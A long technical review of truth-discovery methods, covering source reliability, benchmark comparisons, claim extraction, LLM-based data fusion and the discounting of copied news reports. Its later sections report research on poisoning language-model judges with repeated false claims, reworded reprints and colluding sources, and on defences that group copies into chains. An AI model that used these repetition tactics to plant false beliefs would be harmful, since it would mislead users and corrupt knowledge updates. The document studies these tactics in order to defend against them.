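Another weakness of yes/no questions is that, if neither answer is more likely beforehand, no amount of data can distinguish a solution from its reverse. The reverse changes every answer to its opposite and every reliability r to 1 − r. It makes the claims exactly as probable as the original does, because it only swaps the two terms in the sum above. In the five-site example, every answer is "no" in the reversed solution, and the reliabilities are 1/9 for S1 and S2 and 4/9 for the rest. This solution is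 also stable, so if the loop starts there, the negative weights keep every answer at "no", and the wrong answer to question 7 has a probability of 0.97.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well. Algorithms choose between the two explanations by assuming that sources are, on the whole, better than chance, often by starting from a majority vote. Wang, Abdelzaher and colleagues (2011), in *On Bayesian Interpretation of Fact-finding in Information Networks*, defend this assumption by arguing that a source has no incentive to lie more than half the time, since readers could then reverse its statements and be right more often than not. The argument is reasonable for a liar whose record is known, but a source that repeats a popular misconception may be wrong most of the time on that subject without any incentive to be. Known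 answers to a few of the questions would show which explanation is correct.

Sources with few claims cause a different problem. A site that makes one claim and agrees with the chosen answer scores 2/3, the same as a site that agrees on five questions out of seven. Many web sources make few claims. Waguih and Berti-Équille used a collection of biographical facts in which 771,132 sources made about 14 claims each on average, but one of them made more than 2.8 million. CATD, a relative of CRH, multiplies a source's weight by a factor that grows with its number of claims. This correction does not always improve the results, as CATD's performance on document ratings shows (below).

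When only one source covers a question, it always agrees with the answer, because it supplied the answer. If a sixth council site covered ten committee meetings that nobody else attended, the loop would give it 11/12, more than S1, without any evidence that it was right. Li and colleagues mention a study in which removing questions with no disagreement improved the results, but they advise caution because agreement between several independent sources carries information. Removing only the questions with a single source would be a safer first step.

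Finally, a score that ranks the sources well may not be a probability. As Wang and colleagues point out, knowing that a source ranks 17th doesn't tell anyone how often it is right. They derived a conversion for the simplest algorithms, in which a claim's score is the sum of its sources' scores and a source's score is the sum of its claims' scores:

probability that a claim is true = share of all claims that are true × (score + 1)

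The derivation requires independent sources and assumes that each contributes only a little evidence. In simulations with more than 40 sources, the method misclassified fewer than 1 percent of claims and estimated the sources' reliability to within 3 to 6 points. But the simulated sources were all independent and right at least half the time, so the simulations didn't test for the failures above. On the real stock data, TruthFinder gave the sites an average score of 0.97, although their average accuracy was 0.86, while most other methods scored them too low.

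### Results on stocks and flights

The papers that introduced these methods usually reported gains over majority vote, but independent comparisons have been much less favorable. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* compared 15 methods with majority vote on one day's stock data and one day's flight data. The reference answers came from a vote among five popular financial sites for stocks and from the airlines' own websites for flights. The paper also tested each method using source reliabilities measured against the reference answers, so that the method only had to weight the sources, not estimate their reliability.

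| Method | Stocks | Flights | Stocks, measured reliabilities | Flights, measured reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8% | 86.4% | – | – |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 79.3% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| AccuPr | 89.9% | 86.8% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| AccuSimAttr (separate reliability for each kind of figure) | 92.9% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| AccuCopy (discounts apparent copying) | 89.2% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

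Five of the 15 methods beat majority vote on stocks and four beat it on flights, but none beat it on both. Investment divides each source's trust among its claims and gives trust back to the source for the popular ones. It fell to 76.4 percent on stocks and 75.4 percent on flights.

With measured reliabilities, every method beat majority vote on both data sets. The weighting therefore works, and the errors come mostly from estimating the reliabilities. The last two columns are somewhat optimistic because the same reference answers were used both to measure the reliabilities and to score the results. On flights, groups of inaccurate websites shared their data and often formed the majority, so the loop raised their estimated reliability and lowered that of the sites that were right, as in the example with the three shared mistakes.

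Estimating separate reliabilities worked better over a whole month. AccuSimAttr averaged 94.1 percent on stocks, compared with 92.2 for majority vote, and 95.6 percent on flights, compared with 88.7. TruthFinder beat majority vote on stocks, with 93.0 percent, but fell below it on flights, with 81.8 percent, so testing it on stocks alone would not have revealed its weakness on flights.

More sources did not always help. The Deep Web researchers added websites in order, starting with those that supplied the most correct figures. Most methods did best with five stock sites or nine flight sites, and adding the rest lowered their results. The best single stock site supplied 93 percent of the correct figures, as many as the best method found using all 55 sites.

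### Results on five other collections

Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote 12 algorithms in a common framework and ran them on five real data sets. The winner was different each time.

| Data | Sources | Majority vote's precision | Best method | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 877 | 98.0% | 3-Estimates | 99.4% |
| Flights | 38 | 82.1% | Accu | 91.1% |
| Weather | 16 | 63.1% | TruthFinder | 64.4% |
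| City populations | 4,264 | 82.1% | AccuNoDep | 85.4% |
| Biographies | 771,132 | 70.7% | 2-Estimates | 70.9% |

The table leaves out a method called MLE, which scored 100 percent on the book data. MLE needed the data in a different format, and its other scores imply that this version of the test contained no false claims for it to reject. With MLE included, Waguih and Berti-Équille put the best method's average gain over majority vote at 3.2 points, and concluded that no algorithm had a clear benefit once they counted running time. The 3.2 points overstate the gain a user can expect, because nobody knows in advance which method will do best. On flights, 3-Estimates, the best method in the table for books, had a precision of 70.3 percent, almost 12 points below majority vote. Running time matters less than it did in 2014, but the methods' performance still varies between datasets.

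Their simulations help explain the small gains. When most sources were right most of the time, majority vote and nearly every other method approached 100 percent. When most sources were wrong, the methods usually failed along with majority vote. They all failed when the sources' reliabilities followed an exponential curve from always wrong to always right. That leaves a fairly narrow range in which majority vote makes enough mistakes to be worth correcting but is right often enough to identify the good sources.

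Another weakness is that the reference answers covered 8 percent of the books and less than 0.1 percent of the biographical facts. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) varied the share of known answers in artificial data and found that having few of them biases comparisons between methods. A difference of one or two points in the table may therefore be weak evidence that one method is better.

### Results on crowd workers

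Estimating reliability from agreement works better in crowdsourcing, where workers usually answer separately. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 methods on five data sets. In one, three workers per pair judged whether two product descriptions referred to the same product. In another, 20 workers per tweet judged whether it was positive about a company.

| Task | Majority vote | One reliability per worker (ZC) | Dawid–Skene | CRH (as PM) |
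|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product, accuracy | 89.7% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 89.8% |
| Same product, F1 score | 59.1% | 63.6% | 71.6% | 59.3% |
| Positive tweets, accuracy | 93.3% | 95.1% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Relevance of a document, four options, accuracy | 54.2% | 48.2% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Adult rating of a website, four options, accuracy | 36.0% | 35.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall for the pairs that are the same product. Only about one pair in eight is a match, so calling every pair different would give 88 percent accuracy without finding any matches. Separate error rates help here because one mistake is easier to make than the other. A worker who spots one difference knows that the products differ, but has to check every feature to be sure they match. Dawid–Skene can learn that a "same" from such a worker is stronger evidence than a "different", while a single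 reliability figure gives both answers equal weight.

Methods that estimate a single figure for each worker's quality did worse than majority vote on the document ratings, and CATD did worse still, at 45.3 percent. On the website ratings, no method made much difference. For numerical scores of the emotion in a text, the plain average of ten workers had a mean error of 12.0 points on a scale from −100 to 100. CRH and CATD, which estimate the workers' quality, had larger errors of 13.9 and 16.4.

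Additional complexity rarely improved results. Estimating question difficulty, as GLAD does, brought no significant improvement, and GLAD took 907 seconds on the product data, compared with 1.5 seconds for Dawid–Skene. Zheng and colleagues recommend no single method, but found that Dawid–Skene and two of its extensions generally did best on questions with fixed options.

### When to expect a gain over majority vote

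The size of the majority is a useful first clue to whether an answer is right, but a large majority is strong evidence only if the sources reached their answers independently. When more than half of the websites gave the same stock figure, it was right 98 percent of the time, which left little for a better method to correct. Most of the improvement on stocks came from questions where no answer was given by half the sites. On flights, an answer given by more than half of the sites was right only 88 percent of the time, and one given by 50 to 60 percent of them was right only half the time.

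The sources must also differ in reliability, because if all five council sites were equally reliable, equal votes would be the best rule and estimated weights would only add noise. Each source must answer enough of the same questions as the others for the difference to show. Majority vote must be right on most of those questions, or the loop will start by giving more weight to the wrong sources.

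A builder can check some of this without known answers by running majority vote and at least two other methods, such as one-reliability EM and Dawid–Skene, and listing the questions on which they disagree. In the five-site example, they disagree only on question 7. The builder can then remove one source at a time and run the methods again. If the answer to question 7 changes whenever S1 or S2 is missing, it depends on a few agreements and is worth checking by hand. An answer that stays the same after every removal may still be wrong, because three sites with the same mistakes would also give a stable result.

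## Turning documents into claims and comparing the two approaches on the same data

The methods that estimate reliability from agreement need a table with one row per question and one column per source, and a way to tell when two entries are equal. News sites publish sentences, so a person or a program must first turn these into entries. The algorithm treats a mistake in this step as a disagreement between sources, which may lower the estimated reliability of a site that made no error.

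### A false conflict over a price

Suppose the five council sites all report what the car park sold for:

| Site | Text on the page | Entry after converting the format |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | £1.2 million | 1,200,000 |
| S2 | £1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| S3 | £1.2m | 1,200,000 |
| S4 | £1.44m | 1,440,000 |
| S5 | £1.44m | 1,440,000 |

A program that compares the text character by character finds four different answers, and £1.44m wins with two votes. Under the usual estimate of a track record, S4 and S5 then score 2/3 on this question and the other sites score 1/3. If the program first converts the prices to a common format, £1.2 million wins by three votes to two and the scores are reversed. Scoring errors from formatting can build up over many questions, because a site tends to write all its prices in the same style.

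The remaining conflict may not be real either. £1.44 million is £1.2 million plus 20 percent tax, so all five sites could be right about the same sale. Converting formats can't show this, because the price before tax and the price after tax are different quantities.

Differences like this are common in real data. Li and colleagues studied stock and flight websites, first matching the column names by hand and converting the formats. They then looked for the causes of the remaining conflicts in a sample of stock figures. They attributed 46 percent to differing definitions, such as whether a dividend covered a quarter or a year, and 34 percent to out-of-date figures. Only 11 percent looked like plain errors. For flights, plain errors made up 56 percent, but 33 percent came from definitions, because some sites gave the take-off time as the departure time while most gave the time the plane left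 the gate.

### What the table has to record

| Problem | Example | What the table needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two names for one thing | "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" | One identifier per person |
| Time zones | 18:15 in New York and 15:15 in Los Angeles | One time zone for the whole row |
| Several correct values | One site lists two authors and another lists one | A separate true-or-false row for each name |
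| Different levels of detail | "New York City" and "USA" as a birthplace | A rule that the specific answer also supports the general one |
| Hedged statements | "The council has reportedly sold the car park" | A strength for each claim |
| Changes over time | A company's old and new headquarters | A date in the question |

Language models can do much of this work. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) merged data on video games, companies and music. GPT-5.2 matched labels such as "PS4" and "PlayStation 4", while ordinary code converted dates, numbers and country names. The code handled about twice as many values as the model but did not check whether they were plausible. For example, it accepted an album length of 2,000 minutes, although the figure was probably in seconds.

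Steiner and Bizer used GPT-5.2 to supply reference answers for well-known cases rather than to settle conflicts directly. Their system used these answers to choose a rule for each column, such as taking the median or the most recent value. On the company data, rules chosen with reference answers from people were right 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.9 percent for rules chosen with answers from the model's memory. Giving the model web search raised its figure only to 74.4 percent. Its answers were less useful because it tended to give current headquarters and revenues, while the data described an earlier date. These percentages are rough because the test sets had only 15 to 23 entities each.

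A wide tolerance removes false conflicts but can also hide real ones. Li and colleagues treated times up to ten minutes apart as equal, and allowed numbers to differ by up to 1 percent of the typical value for that column. Under their rule for times, a site that is always eight minutes off would appear perfectly accurate.

Hedges are harder because two kinds of uncertainty look alike in the table. A site's writer may be unsure whether the council sold the car park, or the program may have low confidence in its interpretation of the text. The writer's uncertainty is part of the site's claim. If the sale didn't happen, a site that wrote "reportedly" made a smaller error than one that stated the sale as fact. The program's uncertainty reflects only on the program, not on the site. A builder should therefore store the two as separate numbers.

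### Separating extraction errors from source errors

*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) showed that extraction can badly distort a comparison of sources. The team at Google ran 12 extraction programs on more than a billion web pages and collected 1.6 billion distinct triples, such as (Tom Cruise, birth date, 3 July 1962). The first two parts of a triple form a question and the third is the answer. To produce a triple, a program has to find the words that express a fact, identify the person or thing they refer to, and choose the right relation.

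Of the triples that the team could check against Freebase, a database of manually verified facts, only about 30 percent were correct. In a sample of 25 false triples, the extraction programs had picked out the wrong words in 44 percent, such as taking part of an album's title for the artist. They had matched words to the wrong thing in 44 percent, such as the novel *Les Misérables* instead of the Broadway show, and to the wrong relation in 20 percent. Some triples had more than one error. Only one of the 25 was a false statement that the page itself made. An algorithm that treated every triple as the page's own claim would therefore mostly have measured the accuracy of the extraction programs.

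The same group addressed this in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015). Their model has two layers. The first estimates the probability that a page really makes each extracted claim, and the second uses these probabilities to estimate which answer is true. The model gives each page an accuracy and each extraction program two rates: R, the probability that it extracts a claim the page makes, and Q, the probability that it extracts a claim the page doesn't make.

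In the paper's example, five programs look for Barack Obama's nationality on eight pages. Four pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention his nationality. If each program-page pair counts as a source, the programs' mistakes produce a tie, with 12 votes for each country.

In the first layer, a program that extracts a claim from a page adds ln(R / Q) to the log-odds that the page makes the claim. A program that doesn't extract it adds ln((1 − R) / (1 − Q)), which is normally negative. The best program has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so it adds or subtracts 4.6. A poor one with R = 0.33 and Q = 0.22 adds only 0.4 when it extracts the claim. On one of the two Kenya pages, this poor program extracted "USA" and the other four didn't. The total is −9.4, so the page almost certainly doesn't make that claim.

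The second layer uses the weight ln(nr / (1 − r)) from the Bayesian methods. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page adds 2.7 to the answer it gives. Four pages against two make the probability of "USA" 0.995. The model then updates each page's accuracy:

accuracy = Σ P(page makes the claim) × P(claim is true) / Σ P(page makes the claim)

A claim that the page probably never made has almost no effect on this average. The model also updates R and Q for each program, then repeats the cycle.

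Dong and colleagues applied the model to 2.8 billion triples from over two billion pages, using 16 extraction programs. Most pages supplied fewer than five triples, too few to score on their own, so one version of the model pooled small pages from the same website. They scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

They then hand-checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9, using ten triples from each, and judged 85 trustworthy. Of the others, 12 had mostly trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site's statements that its films are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. So the method found accurate sites that few people link to. But the hand check covered only high-scoring sites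 and triples that the model classified as correctly extracted, so it doesn't measure how often the method gives an accurate site a low score.

Without known answers to start from, the two-layer model estimated probabilities more accurately than the older one-layer model, with a mean squared error of 0.105 instead of 0.131, but it was slightly worse at ranking true triples above false ones. It ranked them better only when the researchers used Freebase to set the starting accuracies. They also used Freebase to score the results, so this improvement may be somewhat overstated.

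The layers can separate the two kinds of error only because several programs read the same page. A builder who uses one language model to extract every claim cannot make this comparison. If the model misreads a common phrase in the same way on 50 sites, the table shows 50 sources agreeing. Having a different model read a sample of the pages, or checking the sample by hand, would give an estimate of R and Q.

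### Articles that only imply a claim

Many articles never state the claim in question. *Evidence-based Trustworthiness* (Zhang, Ives and Roth, 2019) gives the example of a rumour that the television journalist Tom Brokaw wanted his colleague Brian Williams fired. One website took a position on the rumour, while others published articles from which a reader might infer an answer, including one that said Brokaw "reportedly" wanted Williams fired.

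JELTA combines both kinds of evidence. A textual entailment program labels each sentence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither. Because the label may be wrong, the model estimates its reliability φ, between 0 and 1, from the program's score, the similarity between the sentence and the claim, and the names they share. If a source provides true evidence with probability R, the probability of seeing it support a true claim is R × φ, so less reliable labels have less influence. Each source also has an honesty figure for its direct statements, which the model keeps close to the estimated precision of the source's evidence.

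JELTA was tested on Emergent, a collection of rumours checked by journalists, with 201 claims and 589 sources. It was about 4 percent more accurate than a majority vote over the labelled sentences, and about 16 percent more accurate than methods that used direct statements alone. Most of the gain therefore came from reading the articles, and a smaller part from estimating which sources were trustworthy. That is plausible, since the collection averages fewer than five articles per source, which gives little evidence about how trustworthy each one is.

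The entailment program was weak. Before further training, a majority vote over its labels judged fewer than 40 percent of claims correctly. For this test, the researchers trained it further on labelled headlines from Emergent itself, which someone building a system for a new subject wouldn't have. Current language models should read such sentences much better, and the model could use their labels in place of the program's.

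### Prompted models against four explicit methods

A language model can also skip the table and settle the conflict itself. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with explicit methods on three collections: book authors from 894 sources, film directors from 15 and flight details from 38. In each prompt, the researchers listed each source's values for one book, film or flight and asked for the correct value or values. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

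The explicit methods were majority vote, a vote weighted by estimated reliability, the Latent Truth Model (LTM) and DART, which estimates reliability by subject. The researchers scored them all by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On books, the weighted vote had a precision of 0.857 but a recall of 0.146, so its F1 was 0.250, compared with an ordinary average of 0.50.

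| Method | Books | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.577 | 0.583 | 0.787 |
| Reliability-weighted vote | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.821 |
| LTM | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.821 |
| DART | 0.600 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best prompt | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini, range for prompts that name the subject | 0.727–0.782 | 0.793–0.817 | 0.883–0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini, range for generic prompts | 0.376–0.531 | 0.734–0.786 | 0.841–0.912 |
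| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.739 | 0.812 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.336 |

Kucuk and colleagues conclude that prompts worded for the subject consistently beat the explicit methods. The best such prompt did so on each collection, but they chose it using the same data on which they reported its score. On books and flights, all eight prompts of this kind beat every explicit method, so the choice made little difference. On films, the best prompt led LTM by 0.021, but the eight prompts averaged 0.808, which is 0.012 above LTM, and one scored below it.

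Prompt wording mattered much more on books. Generic prompts, which used words like "entity" and "value" instead of "book" and "author", all scored below majority vote.

Another problem with the film result is that Kucuk and colleagues seem to have scored the explicit methods and the prompts against different lists of true directors. Each published recall figure is a fraction of the total number of true directors, so that total can be inferred from the figures. Those for the explicit methods fit a total of 335, and those for the prompts fit 229. If so, a lead of one or two points means little.

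Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low on flights because its recall was 0.215, although its precision was 0.766. It seems to have left out most answers rather than chosen wrong ones. The researchers don't explain why. They limited each reply to 256 tokens, so the model may have run out of space if it explained its reasoning before giving all six flight details, or their program may have failed to read the format of its replies. In either case, the score probably shows little about how the model judges sources, but anyone who used the same prompt with this model would still have lost most of the data.

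### Better matching or better judgment

Memorised timetables explain little of GPT-4o-mini's lead over the explicit methods on flights. When the researchers tested this by replacing identifiers such as AA-1007-MIA-PHX with labels such as FLIGHT-001, the best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, and 15 of the 16 prompts still beat every explicit method.

However, the prompts kept the source names, and the reference answers for this collection came from the airlines' own websites. The example flight in the prompts includes a source called "aa", which suggests that the American Airlines site was among the sources. If so, the model could have found the reference answer by choosing an airline's own data about its flights. It can't have done this every time, because its F1 for actual departure times was only 0.835.

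A stronger reason to doubt that the model was better at judging sources is that each prompt covered a single book, film or flight. The model therefore could not judge a bookseller by its record on other books, as LTM and DART do. Apart from what it had learned in training about the subject and the sources, it had only the information that majority vote uses, which is the values for one item and who gave them.

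It had an advantage in matching values, because the explicit methods treated different spellings and time formats as different answers. Kucuk and colleagues say that this limited these methods' scores on flights. LTM and the weighted vote had identical precision and recall there, which also suggests that something other than their weighting held them back. On books and films, majority vote and the weighted vote were further limited because they chose only one value when several could be correct.

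Results on cleaner data also support this. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, which introduced LTM, used cleaned author lists from the same bookselling website, split into single names. LTM had an F1 of 0.997 and majority vote 0.927, compared with 0.696 and 0.577 in the new comparison. The study by Li and colleagues also converted formats in its flight data and allowed a ten-minute tolerance, and majority vote scored 86.4 percent and AccuCopy 94.3 percent. The tests used different scoring rules and samples, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the differences between the two sets of book scores are far larger than the prompts' lead.

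Kucuk and colleagues kept LTM's default parameters, which may also have hurt its results. LTM has a prior that false entries are rare. Its inventors advise setting the strength of this prior according to the size of the data, and they used one ten times as strong for films as for books.

Most of the lead on books and flights therefore probably comes from matching values and allowing several answers, which is still useful to someone with messy data and no time to clean it. The lead doesn't show that the model is better at choosing which source to believe.

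### An experiment to separate the two

A fair test would give every method the same cleaned table:

1. Convert the values to a common form with a program that can't see the source names or how many sources gave each value, so it can't favour an answer. If the program is a language model, include some invented books and flights, because a model may replace a wrong value with one it remembers. Check a sample of the conversions by hand.
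2. Run the explicit methods and the language model on both the raw and the cleaned values. Let all of them return several answers where several can be correct.
3. Choose the prompts and the algorithms' settings on one set of labelled questions, and report the scores on another.
4. Repeat the test with neutral labels in place of the source names, and without any source that supplied the reference answers.

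The lead over majority vote then has two parts:

gain from matching = majority vote on cleaned values − majority vote on raw values

gain from judgment = model on cleaned values − majority vote on cleaned values

If cleaning doesn't change the model's own score, the gains from matching and judgment add up to its whole lead, which is 0.125 on flights. If cleaning the values raised majority vote from 0.787 to a hypothetical 0.880, matching would account for 0.093 of that lead and judgment for 0.032. Running LTM and DART on the cleaned values would show whether an explicit method could also achieve the gain from judgment.

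The judgment part can still include remembered facts and, without the neutral labels in step 4, knowledge of particular sources. Another version could show the model each source's claims about other items, keeping the same neutral label for each source throughout. If the model's score rises, it is using the sources' records, which the prompts in the original comparison gave it almost no chance to do.

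The comparison should also separate the questions on which all the sources agree once the values are cleaned from those on which they still disagree. When the sources agree, the model doesn't have to choose between them, so any errors it makes come from reading or formatting. Only the questions on which the sources still disagree can show which approach is better at deciding which sources to believe.

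## Discounting copied and coordinated reports

Sources that agree may not have reached their answers independently. Suppose S3 wrongly reports "no" on questions 1, 2 and 7, and S4 and S5 reprint S3's answers to all seven questions. S1 and S2 still report "yes" every time. Only three newsrooms have looked into the council's decisions, and two of them are right on the three disputed questions. Majority vote gets those questions wrong because it counts all five sources.

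As in the earlier example of three shared mistakes, the loop that estimates reliability from agreement rates the wrong sites best and makes their error look certain. Counting the three sites as one source reverses this:

| Votes given to S3, S4 and S5 | Reliability of S1 and S2 | Reliability of S3, S4 and S5 | Weight for yes on question 7 | Weight for no on question 7 | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
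| One each | 5/9 | 8/9 | 0.45 | 6.24 | 0.003 |
| One third each | 8/9 | 5/9 | 4.16 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

The discount must apply from the first round. If the loop starts with an ordinary majority vote and only then cuts each copy's vote to a third, it has already scored the copies at 8/9, and "no" still wins question 7 by 2.08 to 0.45.

A builder who has a record of where each report came from can apply this discount directly, but websites often copy without saying so. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as examples of false stories that spread across the web.

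### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to infer copying from the table of claims alone. A question usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the correct answer but rarely make the same mistake unless one copied the other or both copied a third.

Their model has an error rate ε, a number n of equally likely wrong answers, and a probability c that a copier took any particular claim from the other source. Each question multiplies the odds that two sources are dependent by one of these factors:

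| The two sources give | Factor | Value if ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 1 − c + c / (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 1 − c + cn / ε | 400.2 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

With these settings, one shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as 33 shared correct answers. The figure is too high for common mistakes, such as leaving tax out of a price, because independent sources make them too. One extension of the model therefore gives less weight to wrong answers that many sources share.

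The algorithm then goes through the sources behind an answer one at a time. The first gets a full vote, and each later one gets the estimated probability that it provided the answer independently of the sources already counted:

share of a vote = product of (1 − c × probability of dependence) over the sources already counted

If each pair among three sources has a 0.4 probability of dependence, the sources' shares of a vote are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, which add up to 2.14 votes. Calculating the total from every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08 votes. The full version multiplies each share by the source's accuracy weight.

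The algorithm needs the correct answers to identify shared mistakes, but it can't find the correct answers without knowing which sources copied, so it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating who copied. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy a third. Majority vote gets three employers wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of them, and also estimating each source's accuracy corrects the third.

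The method would fail on the council table. S1 and S2 agree on all seven questions, just as S3 and its copies do, so both groups look equally like copies. Even if the algorithm were certain that both groups were copies, "no" would still win on question 7, by 1.24 votes to 1.2. In the researchers' example, the two better sources sometimes disagreed with each other, which made them look more independent. A single labelled question can be enough to change this result. If an auditor confirms that the answer to question 1 is "yes", S3, S4 and S5 are known to share a mistake. With the settings above, n = 1 and a prior probability of dependence of 0.2, "yes" then leads on question 7 by 1.57 to 1.48.

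Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, counting a list as correct only if it was complete and in the right order. Majority vote was right for 71 of 100 books, much worse than in the later comparison on book data because of this strict standard. Estimating accuracy alone raised the number to 79, discounting copies alone to 83, and doing both to 87. The algorithm identified 508 pairs of bookshops that were probably dependent, but the researchers did not check whether those shops had really copied.

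The shops that others seemed to copy were large but not especially accurate. A vote among the ten shops with the most suspected copiers was right only 58 percent of the time. In simulations where four out of five sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than majority vote.

### Reprints in the news

Most copying in newspapers is legitimate. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 percent had text that overlapped heavily with an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and left out many of the matching articles.

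They also labelled 150 of the matched pairs. In 52, both outlets had printed the same news agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 31 came from syndication, press releases or aggregators. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices. Removing lines that appeared in many articles eliminated most of these.

The researchers then tested whether language models treat reprints as confirmation. They asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had almost nothing to go on except the reports. This is how often the models accepted the claims:

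| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three reprints from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reprints from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reprints from different outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| The same reprints, with a table of original sources | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
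| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Three reprints persuaded the two smaller models far more often than one report did, and the note had no significant effect on either model. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since three reprints from the same outlet persuaded it no more often than one report did. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64 to 76 percent, could have been due to chance. Repetition had also reversed source preferences in tests by Schuster and colleagues, but those tests did not compare different kinds of provenance information.

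Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the provenance notes most consistently, but it discounted the reprints too much. It accepted a single report 64 percent of the time, and it should accept three reprints of one source about as often. When the note said the reprints came from one source, it accepted none of the false claims and none of the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. A false note saying that the reprints were independent did not raise its acceptance rate. None of these four is a current leading model, so a builder should repeat the test on the model in use.

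Medicine has the same problem, because researchers often publish several articles about one clinical trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link these articles and treat the trial as the unit of evidence, while keeping the useful details from each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found that models could give such articles too much weight even when they recognised that the articles came from the same trial.

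### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model ignores notes about copying, a builder can remove the copies from its prompt. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulation of continual learning. A small model kept training on incoming news, and a second model, the judge, decided which claims the small model could learn. The news contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones, and each false claim appeared in one report and ten reprints. Software grouped the near-copies into chains and passed only the earliest report from each chain to the judge.

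This reduced the share of false claims accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points across the four judges, and the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. With phi4 as the judge, the share of false claims about invented people that the small model absorbed fell from 83 to 51 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell only from 88 to 87 percent, because a single report was already enough for that judge to accept a claim.

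Simple counting rules did badly. Requiring three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains still let in many falsehoods, because one missed copy counts as a second source. The software recognised 92 percent of the edited reprints, so the chance of missing at least one of ten copies, and the share of falsehoods let in, was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. An attacker can beat this rule by sending more copies. The rule also blocks any true story that only one newsroom reports.

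The researchers had three language models each reword 200 articles, and the software matched none of the 600 rewrites to the originals. They therefore added a second test, which measures the share of an article's names, dates, figures and quotations that do not appear in an earlier article on the subject. If that share is below 40 percent, the test counts the article as a copy. It identified 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

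The test recognised only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, because journalists usually add names and figures. It is therefore useful for detecting machine-rewritten articles but misses many cases in which newspapers draw on the same source.

In a final experiment, the researchers inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both tests on them. These are the shares of claims the judges accepted:

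| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded by a model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row is too favourable because the researchers had used the same software to find those reprints. The reworded articles don't have this problem. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 percentage points fewer of the true claims once copies were removed, because repetition had helped persuade it of those too. Even when shown every report, phi4 rejected 49 percent of the true claims and Llama 3.2 rejected 66 percent, so removing copies corrected the count of sources but did not make the judges accurate.

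### Reports that share part of their evidence

Three reporters who each read the same council audit are only partly independent, although they don't copy each other. If each misreads a different page, comparing their reports can correct those errors, but an error in the audit itself will appear in all three.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, worked out how much such reports are worth. (A Sybil attack is one party posing as many.) Suppose each report's error is the sum of a shared part with variance σ² and a separate part with variance ν², both normally distributed. The correlation between two reports' errors is then

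ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Averaging k reports shrinks the separate part to ν²/k but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average is therefore as precise as the average of this many independent reports:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

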